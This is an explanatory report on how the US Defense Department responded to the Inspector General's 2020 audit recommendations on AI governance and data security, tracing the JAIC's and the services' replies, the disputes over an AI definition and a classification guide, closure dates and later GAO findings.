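# How the Pentagon responded to the Inspector General's 2020 recommendations on AI governance

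## What the 2020 audit asked for and how a recommendation is closed

The Office of Inspector General (OIG) is the independent internal auditor of the US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also been styled the Department of War since September 2025. In the summer of 2020 the OIG published an audit of how the department governed its artificial intelligence (AI) projects and protected the data behind them. The auditors concluded that the department had no AI governance framework, meaning no settled way to set direction, standards and investment priorities. They also found uneven security at the military sites and contractors they visited. Their recommendations went to four military services, two smaller defence organisations and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which coordinated the department's AI work at the time. The OIG keeps each recommendation open until the responsible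 office proves that it has acted or the OIG drops the recommendation, so the OIG's records show how the department responded to each one.

### What the auditors examined

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (DODIG-2020-098) is dated 29 June 2020 and was published on 1 July. The auditors, who worked from April 2019 to March 2020, first planned to look for gaps in the governance, protection and ownership rights of AI across the department. They then found that no department-wide framework existed and that individual Components (DoD's word for its major organisations, such as a military service or a defence agency) were developing and coordinating AI projects by themselves. They therefore dropped ownership rights from the audit and instead examined how far the department had got in building a framework,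 and whether Components had security controls in place against internal and external cyber threats.

The auditors had difficulty getting an up-to-date list of projects. The department's Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office supplied one with 456 entries, but it was almost a year old and some of the projects had ended. The auditors asked the Components to check and update it, and the updated list had 446. From these they chose six for site visits: one each from the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force, and two that contractors were running for defence agencies. They ordered the projects randomly to avoid favouring any of them, but they called the sample nonstatistical, and six projects are too few to estimate a failure rate for the department.

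### The JAIC's late authority and missed deadline

Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan ordered the creation of the JAIC on 27 June 2018. The centre was to report to the department's Chief Information Officer (DoD CIO), then Dana Deasy, and was meant to speed up the delivery of AI and coordinate the department's work on it, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Defense Establishes Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (2018). However, Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) noted that projects under $15 million stayed with the service or agency that ran them.

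Congress then gave the Secretary of Defense one year to designate a single senior official to coordinate AI work. The requirement was in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, the annual law that sets defence policy (Inside Global Tech, *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context*, 2018). The President signed the Act on 13 August 2018, and the JAIC Director was designated on 2 October 2019, about seven weeks late.

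The title came with a deadline of 30 March 2020, by which the Director had to present a formal AI policy, a division of roles and responsibilities, and a governance structure. JAIC officials admitted to the auditors that they were behind schedule on the framework and gave a later date for issuing it. That date is blacked out in the public version of the report, as C4ISRNET's *Watchdog finds the Pentagon needs to improve artificial intelligence project management* (2020) pointed out. However, an appendix shows that the DoD CIO expected the JAIC to have a framework fully in place by 30 June 2020, one day after the date on the report's cover.

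The JAIC's explanation was that it had lacked the authority. Until October 2019, its officials said, they had no formal power to coordinate AI activities across the department, and they regarded governance as the job of the designated senior official. In the meantime they had put other things first:

- Staffing. The JAIC started with 27 positions, which it filled with people on loan for up to six months. The deputy director thought the constant turnover would make the mission hard to carry out, so the centre concentrated on hiring permanent staff.
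- National Mission Initiatives, the JAIC's name for large projects applying AI to urgent problems. The early ones dealt with disaster relief and with predicting when equipment would need maintenance.
- Ethical principles for military AI. The Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory committee, proposed them in October 2019 and the department adopted them in February 2020.

This explanation is only partly right. The DoD Office of Inspector General lists a governance framework among the tasks the Deputy Secretary had given the JAIC, and in May 2019 the DoD CIO was still saying the centre would develop one. So the JAIC was given the task well before its Director received the title. But a centre that could not direct the services could hardly have made them follow a framework, and once the designation came, it had six months to produce one.

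### The seven elements of Recommendation A.1

In Recommendation A.1, the auditors asked the JAIC Director to establish an AI governance framework with seven elements, lettered a to g. They drew these from interviews with officials and a 2019 study that the JAIC had commissioned from RAND, a research organisation, and did not present the list as complete. Their finding lists only six elements because it combines counting projects with tracking them, which the recommendation separates.

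The first element, A.1.a, is a standard definition of AI, updated at least annually. The 2019 Act had required one by August 2019, but in March 2020 the department still had none. Five organisations gave the auditors five different definitions. The Army's AI Task Force defined AI as a system that could learn on its own. The Air Force included machines doing work that normally needs human intelligence, as well as the software behind "autonomous physical systems". The Strategic Capabilities Office, which runs prototyping projects, defined it as "the rapid use of broad information to inform analytic decision making", which would cover a good deal of ordinary data analysis.

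Managers at the Air Force Research Laboratory disagreed about whether a missile project was AI. A technical manager at the laboratory classed it as AI because it used autonomous technology and algorithms. The project's own manager said it relied on predefined flight formations and was therefore an autonomy project. Either answer can be defended. A system that follows set formations need not learn anything, so the Army's definition would probably exclude it, while the Air Force's definition could well include it. Until someone settles the question, nobody can say whether the missile belongs in a count of AI projects or whether rules for AI data apply to it. The auditors had the same problem with their sample. Some projects that Components had reported as AI did not meet the definition in the 2019 Act, so the auditors had to pick others. RAND had doubted that a single definition would help,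 but the auditors thought the department needed one, at the very least to account for its AI investments.

Recommendation A.1.b was for a security classification guide, which specifies what information about a subject is classified and at what level. The auditors wanted it to ensure consistent protection for the data that AI projects use and produce. No such guide existed for AI. The lead engineer on an Army project called this his biggest governance problem, because he found it hard to tell when publicly available information used to develop an AI system became DoD data that needed more protection. The question matters even for routine applications, such as a system that predicts equipment breakdowns, because an adversary could also use the performance and failure data it works from.

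The auditors recommended a baseline inventory of the department's current AI projects (A.1.c) and a process for identifying, monitoring, tracking and reporting projects at set intervals (A.1.d). As part of that process, the services and other Components must check the resulting list for accuracy. The auditors asked for both because an inventory soon goes out of date without a process to maintain it, as the list of 456 projects had. FedScoop's *The DOD needs to define AI and protect its data better* concluded that the department did not know how many AI projects it had.

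Recommendation A.1.e was for a central repository where Components can store and share AI tools, data, policies and procedures. The JAIC was already supposed to build one under the department's own AI strategy. The auditors wrote that, as of March 2020, the JAIC had taken no steps towards it and had given no timeline. Officials from the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Strategic Capabilities Office said they would welcome it.

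Recommendation A.1.f called for standards for assessing the legal and privacy questions that AI raises in development and use. The auditors illustrated the legal questions with an AI-controlled vehicle that fails to identify an object and makes a fatal decision, which leaves someone to determine who is responsible. Existing law limited what personal information the government could collect, but the department had no privacy standards written for AI. Practice varied by project. One Marine Corps analyst had set up his own process for removing names and birthdays from data before it entered a contractor-led research environment.

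The last element, A.1.g, is a strategy for identifying similar projects and promoting collaboration across the department. The auditors gave suicide prevention as an example. The Marine Corps was developing a tool to identify marines at risk, and a Marine Corps analyst said the Army was using data analytics for a similar purpose. The auditors suggested that the two could build one system for any service to use.

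### The security recommendations

The auditors found security weaknesses at all six sites, and FedScoop noted that the missing controls were basic. Two of the four services did not enforce strong passwords, and two did not review their networks for unusual activity. At a Marine Corps site, the master key to the server room lay unattended on a desk. One contractor did not scan its network for vulnerabilities, and the other left subfolders out of its virus scans. In Recommendation B.1, the auditors asked the chief information officers of the Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force to plan and carry out corrections in five areas: (a) multifactor authentication and strong passwords, (b) monitoring for unusual activity, (c) automatic locking after 15 minutes, (d) monitoring personnel and responding to security incidents (the method is redacted), and (e) securing data centres, server racks and keys.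 Recommendation B.2 has seven parts, which cover mostly the same problems at contractors, plus virus scanning and the prompt repair of vulnerabilities. In it, the auditors asked the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Strategic Capabilities Office to verify that their contractors fix the problems. Staff at the Army and Air Force sites said their projects were using only public data at the time, which limits what an intruder could have taken there, although the auditors expected more sensitive data to follow.

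### How the OIG closes a recommendation

Audited officials review a draft of the report and reply in writing. The final report includes these replies, known as management comments, and the auditors' response to them. The OIG gives each recommendation a status based on the comments. "Unresolved" means that officials have not agreed to act or have not proposed an action that would address the problem. "Resolved" means only that officials and the OIG agree on what to do, and the recommendation stays open until the work is finished and the OIG has proof of it. "Closed" means that the OIG has verified the action.

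For the AI audit, officials with unresolved recommendations had 30 days, until 29 July 2020, to say what they would do. Those with resolved recommendations had 90 days, until late September, to document that they had done it. The department's standing rule, Instruction 7650.03 (Department of Defense, 2014), allowed at most six months from the final report to reach agreement, and disputes that lower levels cannot settle may go to the Deputy Secretary. A separate statute gives the department 12 months to complete the action. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Compendium of Open Office of Inspector General Recommendations* (2021) explains that after this deadline the OIG must name the overdue item in its half-yearly report to Congress. Many recommendations take much longer to close. Of the more than 2,900 that the OIG closed between March 2017 and March 2021, 39 percent were at least two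 years old.

The OIG usually closes a recommendation by reviewing documents, though its staff can also inspect directly. The evidence it requires varies considerably. For the legal and privacy standards in A.1.f, the auditors asked for a signed copy of the new procedures, so closing that item would show that the procedures exist but not that anyone follows them. For A.1.e, they asked for the repository itself, a process for keeping it up to date, and evidence that the JAIC had told the Components about that process.

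The DoD Office of Inspector General (OIG) can also close a recommendation because events have overtaken it, it is no longer relevant or nobody can feasibly carry it out. Closure alone therefore does not prove that the department did what the auditors asked. A Component's own statement is not conclusive either, because Components often told Congress that they had implemented a recommendation without ever asking the OIG to close it. The OIG occasionally reopens a recommendation when it decides that the evidence was insufficient.

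### The tally on the day of publication

The final report started with 34 recommendations, although its text has only 19 lettered items. When a recommendation goes to several Components, the OIG tracks each Component's share separately. The five parts of B.1 went to four services, so they count as 20.

| Addressee | Items | Unresolved | Resolved | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAIC Director | A.1.a to A.1.g | 2 | 5 | 0 |
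| Army CIO | B.1.a to B.1.e | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Marine Corps CIO | B.1.a to B.1.e | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Navy CIO | B.1.a to B.1.e | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Air Force CIO | B.1.a to B.1.e | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | B.2.a, c, e, g | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Strategic Capabilities Office | B.2.b, d, f | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 34 | 8 | 23 | 3 |

Thirty-one of the 34 recommendations were therefore open. The JAIC's two unresolved recommendations concerned the definition and the classification guide. The DoD CIO, responding for the JAIC Director, had only partly agreed with them.

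The number of entries is a poor measure of how much was wrong, because each service received all five parts of B.1 regardless of what the auditors had seen at its site. The Army command that ran the audited project objected that only two of the five applied there. One of the Marine Corps items closed at once because the auditors had seen the system lock after 15 minutes during their visit. Security accounts for 27 of the 34 entries, and the entire missing governance framework for only seven.

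## What DoD officials replied in 2020

The OIG sent its draft report to the audited officials on 30 March 2020, the day the JAIC's governance plan was due. The dated replies are from late April. Dana Deasy, the DoD CIO, answered for the JAIC Director. He agreed with four of the seven governance recommendations and partly agreed with the other three. The OIG accepted his answers on five but considered his plans for a standard definition of AI and a security classification guide inadequate. Most of the officials responsible for security agreed to fix the weaknesses at their sites.

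### The CIO's general objection

Deasy said he supported the recommendations, but he complained that the report "does not completely reflect a number of actions the JAIC took" over the previous year. His main evidence was an AI Implementation Plan that the JAIC had given the Deputy Secretary of Defense, which covered the responsibilities, goals and processes for carrying out the department's 2018 AI strategy. Under the plan, the department would charter an AI Executive Steering Group, an AI Working Group and nine subcommittees, one each for staffing, technical standards, shared infrastructure, testing, automation, responsible AI, intelligence and security, work with other countries, and purchasing and relations with companies and universities.

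The DoD Office of Inspector General answered that it had already credited the JAIC with some progress, such as the ethical principles for AI. It said Recommendation A.1 was meant to add the missing elements to the framework.

Deasy's complaint was partly fair. The JAIC had given the auditors a draft memorandum establishing the steering group in November 2019, but they mention it only in their summary of his reply and in a timeline at the back of the report. However, the framework would still lack a definition or a classification guide until a committee drafted one. In the auditors' account of Deasy's reply, none of the nine subcommittees had a deadline.

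The JAIC gave the same response in public. After the report came out, its spokesman, Lieutenant Commander Arlo Abrahamson, told C4ISRNET that the centre had "already begun implementing a framework that addresses the report's findings". He called the steering committee, working group and subcommittees a key pillar of that work and said he was confident the JAIC was on a good course. He gave no completion date and did not mention the two disputed recommendations. He also said the framework would depend on cooperation across the department. The JAIC needed that cooperation because, as Breaking Defense had pointed out in December 2019, it could offer the services guidance but could not direct them, even after its Director became the senior official for AI.

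### The replies on governance

| Recommendation | Reply | Promised action | OIG's verdict | Proof needed for closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.1.a Definition | Partly agreed | Keep the 2018 strategy's definition | Unresolved | Not set; OIG asked for a further reply |
| A.1.b Classification guide | Partly agreed | A guide for data the JAIC produces or modifies | Unresolved | Not set; OIG asked for a further reply |
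| A.1.c Baseline inventory | Agreed | Existing inventory, then a portfolio review in mid-2020 | Resolved | The corrected inventory and the method of checking it |
| A.1.d Tracking process | Agreed | Annual budget reporting and twice-yearly portfolio reviews | Resolved | Results of the first review |
| A.1.e Central repository | Agreed | The Joint Common Foundation | Resolved | The repository, plus an update process sent to Components |
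| A.1.f Legal and privacy standards | Partly agreed | Standard operating procedures | Resolved | A signed copy of the procedures |
| A.1.g Collaboration strategy | Agreed | More staff, early contact with users, portfolio reviews | Resolved | The strategy |

### The dispute over the definition (A.1.a)

Deasy accepted that a common definition would help the department account for its AI investments, but he said it already had one. In January 2019 the JAIC had recommended using the wording of the 2018 AI strategy, and the steering group had agreed. The strategy describes AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence" and gives examples such as recognising patterns and learning from experience. Deasy argued that changing the definition would be counterproductive and that the steering group should decide whether and when to update it. He also cited the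 2019 RAND study, which he said had found that enforcing one definition across the department would probably be neither feasible nor helpful.

The OIG replied that the auditors kept hearing different definitions because neither Deasy nor the JAIC had ever sent the decision to the Components. It also noted that Deasy seemed to defend a department-wide definition while endorsing the view that one would not help. The dates support the OIG's first point. In November 2019, the JAIC was still drafting the memorandum to establish the steering group, so the group probably endorsed the wording at least ten months after the JAIC recommended it.

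The RAND study gave Deasy less support than he suggested. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, considered three ways of defining AI and found a problem with each:

- A definition by broad goals, such as computers doing tasks that normally require human intelligence, is simple but has no practical use for sorting investments or assessing what skills the department needs.
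- A definition by technique dates quickly, because what people regard as AI changes over time.
- A definition by capability, such as recognising objects in images, has a similar problem because nobody can reliably predict how fast the technology will advance or how people will use it.

Deasy wanted to keep the strategy's wording, which defines AI by broad goals and almost repeats the example that Tarraf and colleagues gave of an impractical definition. They also wrote that the department still needed "some basic level of agreement on the delineation of AI" to track investments and talent. They doubted that adopting a single definition would produce that agreement, however carefully it was worded. Of the 21 interviewees they asked, 11 thought a department-wide definition would be useful, six did not and four had mixed feelings. Some of the sceptics expected the services to interpret any standard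 wording in their own ways.

The auditors' own evidence suggests that the sceptics were right about this. The definition the Air Force gave them, from its 2019 AI annex, used the strategy's wording. Yet two managers of the same Air Force missile project disagreed about whether the project was AI. Sending the strategy's definition to every Component would therefore have addressed the OIG's complaint about communication but not settled the cases that had caused trouble.

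The Deputy Chief of Naval Operations for Information Warfare warned that a single definition of AI could be too broad and proposed types or tiers based on how the department uses AI. He added that the services would need enough detail to classify their projects if the department meant to use the definition for oversight or funding. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency also wanted tiers, because it feared that one definition would force small research projects to meet every security standard. The OIG agreed with the Navy about breadth and detail, but rejected the agency's concern because federal security rules already let organisations adjust controls to the risks of each system.

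The OIG has the stronger argument on whether Deasy had answered the recommendation, because the 2019 defence authorisation act required a definition for use within the department, and Components could not use one if they had not heard it had been chosen. The Navy and RAND are more persuasive about what the definition should look like. Counting investments, deciding security requirements and planning recruitment call for different distinctions, and a short general sentence cannot make all of them. The OIG moved towards this view in its final response, where it asked the JAIC to work with Components on a definition detailed enough for them to track and manage their projects.

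### The dispute over the classification guide (A.1.b)

Deasy agreed that the department needed comprehensive security guidance for AI, and said the JAIC was already writing a classification guide. The guide would draw on one written in 2017 for Project Maven, which uses AI to identify objects in images and video. The Secretary of Defense had also given the JAIC Director original classification authority, the power to make the initial decision to classify information, up to the top secret level.

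Deasy and the OIG disagreed about the scope of the JAIC's classification guide. Deasy said that when the JAIC used another organisation's data, it would follow that organisation's classification rules unless it had explicitly modified the data. He asked the OIG to delete "used and" from the recommendation, so that the guide would protect only data "produced" for AI projects. The OIG refused. It read his plan as covering only data that the JAIC itself produced or modified, and cited the 2019 act, which requires the senior official to develop classification guidance for "all AI-related activities" in the department. It wanted Components to use the JAIC's guide as a baseline for writing their own.

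The OIG's position is stronger on both the law and the practical need, although Deasy's practical concern was reasonable. A service that collects sensor data usually knows better than the JAIC what an adversary could learn from it, and two sets of rules for the same data could conflict. But the OIG was not asking the JAIC to overrule anyone, and a common baseline would leave room for the services' own rules. Deasy's narrower guide also would not have helped the Army engineer who could not tell when public information used to develop an AI system became DoD data. The engineer's question was about data going into a system, which Deasy wanted to remove from the recommendation.

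The services also broadly wanted central guidance. The Navy agreed with the recommendation. The director of the Army's AI Task Force asked the JAIC for overarching guidance but opposed identical rules for everyone, because the Army's AI work ranged from fully releasable to highly classified. He also warned that attackers might reverse-engineer a trained model to find its weaknesses and recover parts of the original data. A guide therefore has to consider what attackers could learn from a finished model, as well as the sensitivity of each dataset.

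### Counting projects and sharing tools (A.1.c to A.1.e)

For the baseline inventory, Deasy cited a 2019 data call that the JAIC had coordinated with the Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office. He said RAND had verified the resulting list and the OIG's audit had refined it. This account was generous, because the auditors had judged that office's list too unreliable to show how many AI projects the department had. But they were willing to accept the corrected version, so most of the evidence needed to close A.1.c already existed.

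Deasy offered two ways of keeping the inventory current. His August 2019 guidance required Components to report AI investments in an annual budget document covering information technology and cyberspace. The JAIC would also hold a biannual portfolio review with all Components, beginning in mid-2020. Tarraf and colleagues had recommended an annual or biannual review to check whether AI spending matched the department's strategy and to find gaps and barriers. Deasy offered the review in answer to three recommendations, on the inventory, tracking and collaboration, so any delay would affect all three.

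Budget reporting was bound to miss some projects, because the department's budgets did not account for AI when it was a small part of a larger platform, according to a RAND finding quoted by Breaking Defense. Without an agreed definition, each Component would also still decide for itself what to report. The OIG accepted the plan anyway. Recommendation A.1.d called for reporting at set intervals and for Components to check the list, but to close it the OIG asked only for the results of the first review, showing that the JAIC had identified, monitored, tracked and reported projects.

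On the repository, Deasy pointed to the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform that would operate at several classification levels. It would give developers source code, models, algorithms and AI tools, as well as access to high-performance computers, test ranges and cloud services. He said the JAIC had designed it. The auditors had written that the JAIC had taken no steps towards a repository as of March 2020, and the OIG published both statements without reconciling them. The auditors' summary of Deasy's reply includes no date for opening the platform.

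The Navy asked the JAIC to publish a set of data categories for the repository, and the OIG agreed that this would be useful. The categories could matter as much as the platform, because storing data in one place would solve only the problem of access. Tarraf and colleagues had found that people often could not trace, understand or access the data the department had, and that different systems collected it in incompatible forms.

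### Procedures in place of standards (A.1.f)

Deasy partially agreed with the recommendation on legal and privacy standards, which led to a compromise. He argued that no single standard could apply because every case is different to some degree, so the JAIC would instead develop standard operating procedures with the appropriate lawyers. A standard might specify when a project needs people's consent to use their personal information, whereas a procedure might specify only who must review the project, when, and what they must consider, leaving the reviewers to decide what is acceptable.

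The OIG accepted this because procedures would still give Components and contractors guidance on avoiding violations of the law and civil liberties. That seems reasonable for legal questions, since a maintenance tool and an armed vehicle raise very different ones. The OIG had also noted the concern, recorded by RAND, that too many rules could discourage innovation. The compromise is less convincing on privacy. The auditors had wanted standards that included guidance on collecting personal information and obtaining consent, but to close the recommendation they required only a signed copy of the procedures, which did not have to cover either subject.

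Deasy also wanted to broaden the recommendation to include guidance or policies for the responsible and ethical use of AI, citing the Secretary of Defense's February 2020 memorandum on AI principles. The OIG kept the original text, which mentions only legal and privacy considerations, saying the revision would not affect the recommendation's substance. When it accepted Deasy's plan, however, the OIG described the promised procedures as being for "responsible and ethical development".

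### Collaboration between Components (A.1.g)

Deasy's reply on collaboration mostly described planned activities. New staff in fiscal year 2021 would help the JAIC identify existing projects and help eliminate duplicate or failing ones. Its Missions Directorate would talk to users and the services' programme offices early and often, and the new committees would improve information about proposed projects. The JAIC had money to expand, as its budget had grown from $89 million in fiscal year 2019 to $268 million in 2020, according to the Department of Defense. The OIG considered the plan sufficient but said it would close the recommendation only when it received an actual strategy.

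The auditors had suggested that the Marine Corps could develop a suicide prevention tool with the Army. The Marine Corps asked them to add that this should happen only if it was technically feasible and a better use of money. It said that the services routinely coordinated, but that they could not currently see all of each other's projects. This limited visibility supports the auditors' case for a strategy, since services cannot work together on projects they do not know about.

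### The security replies

The Army, Marine Corps and Air Force agreed with all five parts of Recommendation B.1 but described very different actions. The Army cited its cybersecurity regulation of April 2019, the month the audit began, so the regulation was probably in force when the auditors found the weaknesses. The OIG therefore asked how the Army would enforce its rules on passwords and automatic locking. The Marine Corps described changes at the audited site, including strong passwords on laptops and a safe for the master key to the server room. The OIG asked for evidence of the changes it had not already confirmed.

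The Air Force responded to all five parts by promising a memorandum by 1 July 2020 that would remind the officials who authorise its systems to follow existing security guidance. The OIG agreed to close the parts once it had received the memorandum and, for most of them, checked that it covered the weakness in question. The OIG could therefore close them without checking whether the audited laboratory had changed its systems.

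The Defense Threat Reduction Agency also agreed with its four recommendations and reported that its contractor had fixed or begun to fix the problems. The OIG kept all four open until it received proof, such as system settings or notes from a site visit.

The Navy disputed the only weakness the auditors found at its site, which concerned physical security. It argued that the rules did not require the control at issue for systems at that level of risk. The auditors replied that the site would later store DoD data from other AI projects and would then need to monitor physical access. The public report hides the exact control, so outsiders cannot fully judge who was right. The Navy did not respond to the recommendations themselves, and the OIG marked all five as unresolved. These were five of the report's eight unresolved items.

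The Strategic Capabilities Office agreed to two of its three recommendations and disputed the third, which covered monitoring personnel and responding to security incidents (B.2.f). The office said that federal standards did not require the measure the auditors wanted, and that its contractor's building already had badge readers, locked doors, a roving patrol and guards on duty around the clock. It said paying for more would not be "fiscally prudent". The OIG answered that a patrol could miss an incident in an area it had just left, and that the existing measures did not adequately cover insiders with permission to enter. It asked the office to explain how and when it would comply, or to provide a signed statement from its chief information officer accepting the risk of not adding the control.

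## Which recommendations were closed, and when

The OIG closed all seven governance recommendations within 21 months of the audit. Four had left its list of open recommendations by 31 March 2021, and the other three by 31 March 2022. The security recommendations took much longer. Three of them, which almost certainly belong to the Marine Corps, were still open in October 2025, more than five years after the audit.

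### How the OIG's lists record a closure

The main evidence is the Compendium, the OIG's yearly report on recommendations still open on 31 March. Until 2022 it gave the age of each open recommendation and, unless the text was classified or redacted, its wording. Recommendations drop off the list when the OIG closes them. Valerie McMichael, the OIG's technical director for follow-up, agreed with this description in a Federal News Network interview about the 2022 edition. A recommendation that appears one year and is missing the next was therefore very probably closed in between, but the lists seldom give the exact date or the evidence the OIG accepted for closing it.

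An item can also disappear from its usual place because the OIG has transferred it to another office. In the year to March 2022, for example, 35 recommendations moved from the military services to the department's health affairs office. The AI recommendations do not seem to have been transferred. In 2021 the JAIC's items were in the DoD CIO's section. A year later, the OIG listed none of them there or under the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense, and the JAIC had no section of its own. In 2025, the OIG's entry for the audit on a website that federal inspectors general share covered every office the audit had addressed and contained no open governance items.

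The DoD Office of Inspector General's Compendium last listed individual recommendations in 2022. In 2023, the office moved the list to its website, which it updates quarterly, and kept only summaries and totals in the Compendium. To work out when a recommendation was closed after that, an outsider has to compare copies of the web pages saved at different times.

### The seven governance recommendations

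| Recommendation | Status in June 2020 | When the OIG closed it |
|---|---|---|
| A.1.a Definition | Unresolved | Between 29 June 2020 and 31 March 2021 |
| A.1.b Classification guide | Unresolved | Between 29 June 2020 and 31 March 2021 |
| A.1.c Baseline inventory | Resolved | Between 29 June 2020 and 31 March 2021 |
| A.1.d Tracking process | Resolved | Between 29 June 2020 and 31 March 2021 |
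| A.1.e Central repository | Resolved | Between 31 March 2021 and 31 March 2022 |
| A.1.f Legal and privacy standards | Resolved | Between 31 March 2021 and 31 March 2022 |
| A.1.g Collaboration strategy | Resolved | Between 31 March 2021 and 31 March 2022 |

Surprisingly, the OIG closed the recommendations on the definition and the classification guide before the three it still listed in March 2021. It had rejected Deasy's plans for those two but accepted his plans for the other three from the start. The lists do not include what the JAIC submitted to settle the two disputes. Deasy may have given way, or the OIG may have accepted something closer to his original position.

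*Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, still cited the 2018 strategy's definition a year after A.1.a had closed. This is slight evidence that the JAIC never replaced the definition Deasy had defended, although it may have sent it to the Components or added detail. It is unclear whether the OIG got the wider coverage it wanted in the classification guide, including coverage of data that AI projects use.

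The OIG probably closed the last three items because it was satisfied with what the JAIC had done. The 2022 Compendium has a chapter on unimplemented recommendations that the OIG had closed since the previous edition. It lists 17, of which 14 concerned operations in Afghanistan and none belonged to the DoD CIO. The 2021 edition has no such chapter, so the first four items cannot be checked this way, but the OIG describes such closures as rare.

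The JAIC was quick by the department's standards. Only 27 percent of the 1,456 recommendations open across the department in March 2021 were closed during the following year, including all three of the JAIC's. The OIG also considered changes to policy and guidance one of the main reasons recommendations stay open for years. Such changes accounted for 51 of the 195 recommendations that had been open for at least five years in March 2022.

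The first four items met the statutory 12-month deadline for completing action. The other three may have missed it, because they closed during a period that ended nine months after the deadline. The department issued its Responsible AI memo during that period, in May 2021. It issued its Responsible AI strategy in June 2022, after all seven items had closed.

### The security recommendations

Eighteen of the services' 20 security items were open when the audit came out. By March 2022 the number had fallen to 11, and by October 2025 to three.

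| Service | Open in June 2020 | Open on 31 March 2022 | Open in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | B.1.a to B.1.e | B.1.c | None |
| Marine Corps | B.1.a, B.1.b, B.1.e | B.1.a, B.1.b, B.1.e | B.1.a, B.1.b, B.1.e |
| Navy | B.1.a to B.1.e | B.1.b, B.1.e | None |
| Air Force | B.1.a to B.1.e | B.1.a to B.1.e | None |

A service's first reply was a poor guide to how quickly it would close its recommendations. The Navy had not responded to any of its five in 2020 but had closed three by March 2022. By then the Army had one still open, on automatic locking after 15 minutes. The Air Force had not closed any, although it had agreed to all of them.

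The Air Force's delay is the hardest to explain. The OIG had been willing to accept the Air Force's promised reminder memorandum as proof, yet all five items were still open 21 months after the memorandum was due. The OIG classed none of them as unresolved, so the two sides still agreed on what to do. Either the Air Force had not sent the memorandum or the OIG had found it inadequate.

At least four of the Air Force's items, including those on passwords and automatic locking, were still open in May 2024. They had all closed by May 2025, after almost four years or more. That is slow but not exceptional. According to the DoD OIG's *Status of Recommendations as of December 31, 2024*, 26 percent of the 546 recommendations it closed in the preceding year had taken at least four years.

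The seven contractor recommendations had also been closed by 2025, including B.2.f, which the Strategic Capabilities Office had disputed. The 2025 entry does not record whether the office added the control or formally accepted the risk.

The DoD OIG does not name the service responsible for the last three items, but it appears to be the Marine Corps. Each item's identifying number ends in 2, and the Marine Corps is second in the recommendation's list of services (Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force). The 2022 list supports this reading. Items ending in 4 included B.1.a and B.1.c, and the Air Force, which is fourth in the order, was the only service with both open in 2022. The Marine Corps was the only other service that still had B.1.a open, and its three open items were the same three that remain.

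These three open items concern authentication, network monitoring and physical security, and the OIG does not class any of them as significant. In 2020, the Marine Corps had already reported stronger passwords and a safe for the server room key. It may have fixed some of the weaknesses without giving the OIG enough proof, so the open items do not prove that the site is still insecure. Still, if the Marine Corps had carried out such simple measures, it should have been able to document them within five years.

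### What GAO found after the closures

GAO published its review, a public version of a sensitive report from February, on 30 March 2022. The OIG's first list with no governance items was dated the next day. The reviewers examined nine AI strategies and plans, interviewed officials and surveyed the department. They covered many of the same subjects as the OIG's recommendations, including AI terminology, the inventory, the Joint Common Foundation and collaboration, although they were not checking those recommendations. Their findings therefore offer a way to test whether the closed recommendations had solved the problems behind them.

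GAO made seven recommendations of its own, and the department agreed with all of them. SOFX, a defence news site, reported that the department had not fully implemented any by November 2023. By April 2026, GAO had closed six as implemented. Three of those concerned what AI strategies should contain, how often the department should review them and how it should measure progress. GAO closed these three based on a new AI strategy issued in November 2023 and implementation guidance from 2024.

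#### The inventory

Congress had required the JAIC to produce an initial inventory of AI projects in 2021, and received the figures that April, just after the OIG had closed the recommendations on a baseline inventory and a tracking process. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) put the Navy second, with 215 projects. Other defence organisations had about 125, the Air Force 80 and the Marine Corps 33. These add up to about 453 even without the Army, which had the most, while the updated list that the auditors had used showed 446 for the whole department. The two counts may have covered different things, so the number of projects had not necessarily grown.

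The new inventory also left out classified projects and those funded from operations and maintenance accounts, because the department could not yet track its AI budgets in enough detail. The OIG had closed A.1.d by March 2021, but the annual budget reporting that Deasy had promised did not yet cover all of the department's AI work. The JAIC could meet the OIG's conditions for closure even with large gaps in the inventory.

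Officials told GAO they would fill the gaps in later phases. GAO found that they had no overall plan and recommended one covering all requirements, activities and milestones. The department promised the plan by the end of 2022 but produced it only after an October 2023 presidential order on AI led the White House budget office to ask for a plan to capture AI investments. GAO then closed its recommendation. Because GAO had asked only for a plan, the closure does not show that the department now has a complete inventory.

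#### The Joint Common Foundation

Deasy responded to the recommendation for a central repository with the JAIC's shared platform, and the OIG had closed the recommendation by March 2022. That month, GAO was still asking for a plan with requirements and milestones for developing the platform and bringing users onto it. The OIG's conditions for closure had not included how many people used the platform.

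In January 2023 officials told GAO that they had merged key areas of the Joint Common Foundation into Advana, the department's data analytics platform, and provided a plan for future AI development tools. By September 2025 the department had stopped supporting the Joint Common Foundation. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which had taken over the JAIC's functions in 2022, told GAO that it had developed alternatives to meet the same needs and that individual users and programmes across the department had adopted them. GAO accepted this and closed its recommendation.

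The auditors wanted one place for tools, data, policies and procedures, and GAO's account does not establish that the replacements provide it. GAO mentions "alternative solutions" in the plural and relies on the CDAO's own memo as evidence that people use them. Replacing the platform was not necessarily a failure, since a merger with a system people already used could have made sharing easier. Still, the OIG's closed recommendation refers to an acceptable repository that the department has since abandoned.

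#### Terminology and collaboration

A year after the OIG closed its recommendation for a standard definition of AI, GAO recommended that the department set a timeline and issue guidance for common AI terminology. The two recommendations differ, since an organisation can agree on what AI is and still use other terms inconsistently. But the OIG had wanted a definition partly so that Components would classify their projects the same way, and GAO's recommendation suggests that the department still lacked the shared vocabulary to do so.

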